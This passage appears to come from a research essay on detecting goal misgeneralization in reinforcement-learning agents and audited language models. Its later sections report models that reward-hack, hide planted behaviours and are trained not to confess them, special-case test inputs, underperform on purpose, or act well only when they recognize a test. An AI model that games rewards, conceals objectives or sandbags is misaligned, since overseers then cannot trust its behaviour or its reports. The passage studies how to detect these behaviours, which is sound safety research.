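Each premise is only partly true. Activations must encode anything that affects behaviour, so if moving the coin in a CoinRun level changes the agent's action, it also changes the activations that lead to that action. If moving the coin changes nothing in the last hidden layer, the agent can't be heading for the coin. But the agent need not encode the goal itself. The maze agent may have reached the corner through separate tendencies to go up and right, and researchers found only reflex-like associations in Craftax.

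It is hard to tell what a representation encodes. In ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is always next to the end wall, so a probe trained to detect the coin could detect the wall instead and still get a perfect score. Even a correct reading may not hold in other environments. In the maze agent, high activation in channel 121 nearly always indicated the way to the cheese in mazes like those used in training, but usually did not in others.

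### Why training can't tell the two goals apart

Armstrong and colleagues point out that, on ordinary CoinRun levels, a reward for reaching the coin is the same as a reward for reaching the right end of the level.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a transition reachable if the agent can get to it from some starting state. Suppose two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, agree on every transition reachable in training. Value iteration starts with all values at zero, and each round updates a state's value using only the rewards of its transitions and the previous values of the states that can follow it. Any state that can follow a reachable state is also reachable, so if the values under R₁ and R₂ match on reachable states in one round, they also match in the next. V* and Q* are therefore identical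 on all reachable states. The same argument applies to the bisimulation metric, because each round of its calculation uses only the rewards of two reachable states and the previous distances between the states that can follow them.

A representation that perfectly reflected values or bisimulation distances on the training states would therefore be the same for both goals, and so would anything computed from it, such as a probe's score. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an object is the same for two reward functions, anything computed from it is too.

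If the two designers start from the same weights and use the same random seeds, their agents receive the same rewards at every step, so every update is identical and both designers end up with the same network. No one can therefore tell from the network's internals which reward its designer had in mind.

The network may still have one goal rather than the other, because its weights determine what it will do when the coin is somewhere else. But the reward did not determine which goal it would have, and evidence from training levels can't show which one it has.

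For example, suppose a level is a row of squares numbered 0 to 10, with the agent on square 5. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

| | Coin on square 10 (training) | Coin on square 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the goal is the coin | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Value if the goal is the right end | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Best step towards the coin | right | left |
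| Best step towards the right end | right | right |

The two starting states are bisimilar if reward depends only on reaching the right end, but their bisimulation distance is 1.33 if it depends only on getting the coin. This distance gives a weight of 1 to differences in reward and γ = 0.9 to the distance between next states. Moving left twice earns a reward of 1 in one level. In the other, it earns nothing and leaves a value of 0.53 to be collected, so the distance is 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.53) = 1.33. The two goals give different distances only when the comparison includes a level with a moved coin.

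An encoder can ignore the coin without doing worse in training. One encoder might compute f(x,c,e), where x, c and e are the positions of the agent, the coin and the right end of the level. In training c always equals e, so a second encoder that computes f(x,e,e) produces the same activations on every training image without using the coin. Both encoders therefore get the same loss, whether it is based on values, actions, self-prediction or bisimulation distances. A reconstruction loss can also be the same, because the decoder can learn to draw the coin at the right end.

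Two goals can be separated by changing what actions do, such as by making a floor slippery, as well as by moving an object. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers such changes. If the reward depends on the next state, and the training data depend only on each action's average reward, another reward function can match the true one in training and take any value wherever the effects of actions change.

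### Goal-environment ambiguity

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines this problem formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution of situations used in training. The second goal diverges substantially from the first if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for the second does very badly on the first. The paper proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

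The result's two main assumptions are that the agent is optimal under every training distribution and that the training method may output any such agent, without favouring any of them. Real training favours some agents over others. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, for instance, shape usually influenced agents more than colour. The theorem therefore shows that a wrong goal is possible, but not that it is likely. The paper's related theorem about honest answers concerns training that depends only on behaviour, and the researchers suggest future work on feedback based on a model's internals.

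The definition requires two ambiguous goals to have the same optimal policies but not the same rewards, so their values can differ. This difference is of limited help in detecting a wrong goal. If the coin gave a reward of 1 and the right end gave 2, an agent's value estimates would reflect whichever reward it had received in training. The designers already know that reward, and the policy could still follow either goal.

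An observer who knows an agent's goal but not its beliefs can also fail to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent that maximizes a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure influences the outcome. Two causal models fit everything an observer has seen, but they favour opposite treatments if a second drug holds every patient's blood pressure at one level. The observer can work out only that the difference between the agent's expected utilities for the two treatments lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

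Access to the agent's world model could settle such a case. It could also help diagnose apparent wrong goals, since an agent may walk away from a coin because it pursues something else or because its internal map puts the coin in the wrong place. Arghal and colleagues probed language models for maps partly so that they could judge each move against the model's own map.

### Levels that separate the goals

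A single training level where the intended and wrong goals conflict removes the exact ambiguity between them, but training may still fail to rule out the wrong goal if such levels are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing and training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal can meet that standard. If every level after training is distinguishing with C = 0.5, the same policy will fall more than 0.5 short of the best possible return.

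Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so an adversary that searches for high-regret levels will choose those. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available levels.

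The experiments used three grid-world games. When levels were sampled randomly, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games unless at least about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. The most flexible adversary, given the exact best return for each level, kept agents from learning the wrong goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But with estimated returns, it did worse than random sampling in a game with keys and chests.

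This method needs a simulator that can produce levels distinguishing the intended goal from wrong ones, and a reward that is correct in those levels, but no list of possible wrong goals or access to activations. Sometimes a little variety in the training levels is enough, without any search. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that CoinRun agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level also collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

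Researchers can test an existing agent on images of levels where the coin and the wall are apart, to check which of the two its activations follow. They can also change only the activations that seem to represent the coin. In principle this works even on a training image, where the coin and the wall are together, although it may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Comparing checkpoints could show when in training the activations stopped responding to the coin. Knowing which features networks tend to favour helps researchers choose which ones to test for, and Brown and Young predicted many of these preferences from training history without looking at activations.

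### When does looking inside add anything?

Once researchers have an image in which the coin and the wall are apart, they can run the policy on it to see what the agent would do. Measuring the activations can't improve on that result for that image, so an internal test is useful only if it helps predict what the agent would do in other situations.

Representations might reveal a wrong goal first in several situations. If the coin and the wall are both to the right, a move to the right doesn't show which one the agent is heading for, but a decoded plan could show where it will stop. Researchers may also lack a good list of candidate goals, and an unexpected feature in the network could suggest one. Understanding a mechanism could cover many situations at once. For example, if the first layer discarded all information about the coin, researchers would not need to test thousands of coin positions.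 Finally, a capable language model might behave well because it recognizes a test, and its outputs during the test would then be misleading.

None of these conditions held in a small 2026 experiment on reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. A researcher used reinforcement learning to train a language model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic. The program that checked the answers had a deliberate bug that made it accept both the correct answer and the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. To make the bug easy to find, the researcher showed that wrong result in each prompt as a previous attempt. Within about five training steps, the model was copying it every time.

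Given one hacked answer and one honest one, a linear probe on the model's activations identified the hacked one 99.8 percent of the time. But a simple check of whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right every time. Before the model began its answer, when a warning would have been useful, the probe was right only 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The researcher then changed the checker to require written steps. This could have led the model to disguise its copying, but the model learned to do the arithmetic instead. Because no subtler hacks appeared, the experiment doesn't show that probes fail on them. It also used only one small model, with a single run of each version.

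### Flagging unfamiliar levels

An agent might not need to reveal its goal if it could detect unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Trinh and colleagues tested this with a CoinRun agent trained on ordinary levels. In 1,000 levels with moved coins, they let the agent hand control to an expert for one step whenever a warning signal crossed a threshold.

Five of the signals measured uncertainty in the agent's action probabilities. All five helped the agent collect more coins than it did alone, but they did worse than asking for help at random moments. With these signals, the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Another signal came from an anomaly detector, which learns what familiar inputs look like and scores how far a new one departs from them. The detector worked better on the agent's second-to-last layer than on raw images, but it still did only about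 as well as random asking, and its requests were unrelated to the coin's appearance.

The row of squares suggests why activations can be a poor place to look for anomalies. An ideal bisimulation encoder for "reach the right end" would represent the level with the coin on square 3 exactly as it represents the ordinary level, so a detector that receives only those activations could not tell the two apart. A representation that fits the wrong goal more closely contains less information about the change that matters for the right goal.

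Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 19 tasks, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three tasks, and asking at random was again hard to beat. They also trained policies directly on the test tasks to decide when to ask. In 15 of the 19 tasks, these policies did better when their input included the raw observation than when it contained only the agent's activations or action probabilities. Many of the new tasks were harder or larger versions of the training tasks, so the results are better evidence about loss of skill than about wrong goals.

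### Reading a policy from a decision tree

In one case, researchers read a faulty policy before testing it, but the policy was a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the observation that ends in an action, rather than a neural network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which uses PPO to train such trees. After pruning, they averaged about 50 nodes.

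The researchers trained a decision tree on DistShift, a small grid world where the goal and lava stayed in the same places throughout training. The agent always reached the goal, but the tree's rules showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. When the researchers then moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it on levels with random positions, the new tree included a rule for recognizing the goal and solved the changed levels.

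This was an easy case in some ways, because the environment exists to test for this kind of failure and the researchers knew what to look for. It was also not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because an agent that gets stuck is no longer competent.

The approach is also hard to apply to existing networks. Researchers can train a tree to imitate a network, but the tree may behave differently. On a pendulum task, a neural network scored −191 on average, while imitating trees scored −1,251 or −854, depending on their depth. Training a tree from the start avoids this mismatch, but tree-based models struggle with images and text (Marton, 2026, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*).

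### Audits of language models

Audits of language models test detection more directly, because researchers plant a behaviour and then check whether an auditor finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to admit it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

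With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0 percent by using another model to write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. No tool that read or changed activations did as well. One that steered models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the steering produced false confessions.

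Internal tools helped with some models. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent when the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it and had used the weaker method of training against confession. When the researchers had used the stronger method, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with conversation alone.

The investigator also missed evidence from its tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. A tool that splits activations into interpretable features found some related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable investigator might do better with the same evidence.

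Sheshadri and colleagues also describe two earlier audits by people. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward. In the other, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

Success at finding planted behaviours may not carry over to misgeneralized goals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models trained on a narrow topic with the same models before that training. The researchers gave both versions unrelated web text and subtracted their average activations on the first five tokens (words or parts of words). The difference alone often pointed to the topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference produced words such as "culinary". An investigator with this information identified the broad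 purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

The researchers suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting to uniform data, and mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed them. A misgeneralized goal has no separate stage of training to leave such a trace. The CoinRun agent learned to run right and to jump over enemies from the same levels, so subtracting an earlier checkpoint would reveal its goal and its skills together. A planted behaviour also has a known correct description and is directly demonstrated or described in the training data, whereas no CoinRun training level showed the agent running past a coin.

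### A protocol for CoinRun

A fair test would ask whether internal evidence can forecast behaviour that nobody has yet observed, and whether it does so better than simpler methods. It could proceed as follows:

1. List the candidate goals, such as the coin, the end wall and moving right, and write down what each predicts when they conflict.
2. Make images with both the coin and the wall, with only one of them, and with neither. Add controls in which an irrelevant object of similar size moves. Set aside a separate group of playable levels for the final step.
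3. Measure how much each layer's activations change when only the coin, only the wall or only the control object moves. Train probes for the coin's position on some of these images and test them on others, with raw pixels and an untrained network as baselines.
4. Copy the activations that represent the coin from one real image into another, and measure how the action probabilities change. Do the same for the wall and the control object.
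5. Use these results to forecast where the agent will go in the reserved levels. Make a second forecast from the policy's outputs on the images from step 2, and a third from what is known about the features that networks favour.
6. Run the agent in the reserved levels and compare the forecasts. Repeat this with several random seeds. To test for early warning, make the forecasts from early checkpoints and compare them with what the finished agents do.

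The conclusions apply only to the listed candidates and to levels like the ones tested.

| Outcome | Conclusion it would justify |
|---|---|
| Moving the coin never changes the last hidden layer, but moving the wall does | The agent isn't pursuing the coin. The wall remains a candidate. |
| A probe finds the coin, but copying its activations doesn't change the action | The network stores the coin's position, but there is no evidence that it uses it. |
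| Copying the coin's activations redirects the agent to the coin's new position, and copying the wall's has no effect | The coin's position guides the agent. |
| Both the coin's and the wall's activations redirect the agent | The agent has competing tendencies, and which one wins may depend on distance. |
| No candidate has more effect than the control object | The list or the method has missed something, and the goal remains unknown. |
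| The internal forecast is no better than the other two | Looking inside added nothing for this agent. |
| The internal forecast from early checkpoints is better across seeds | Representations can give early warning of a wrong goal in agents trained this way. |
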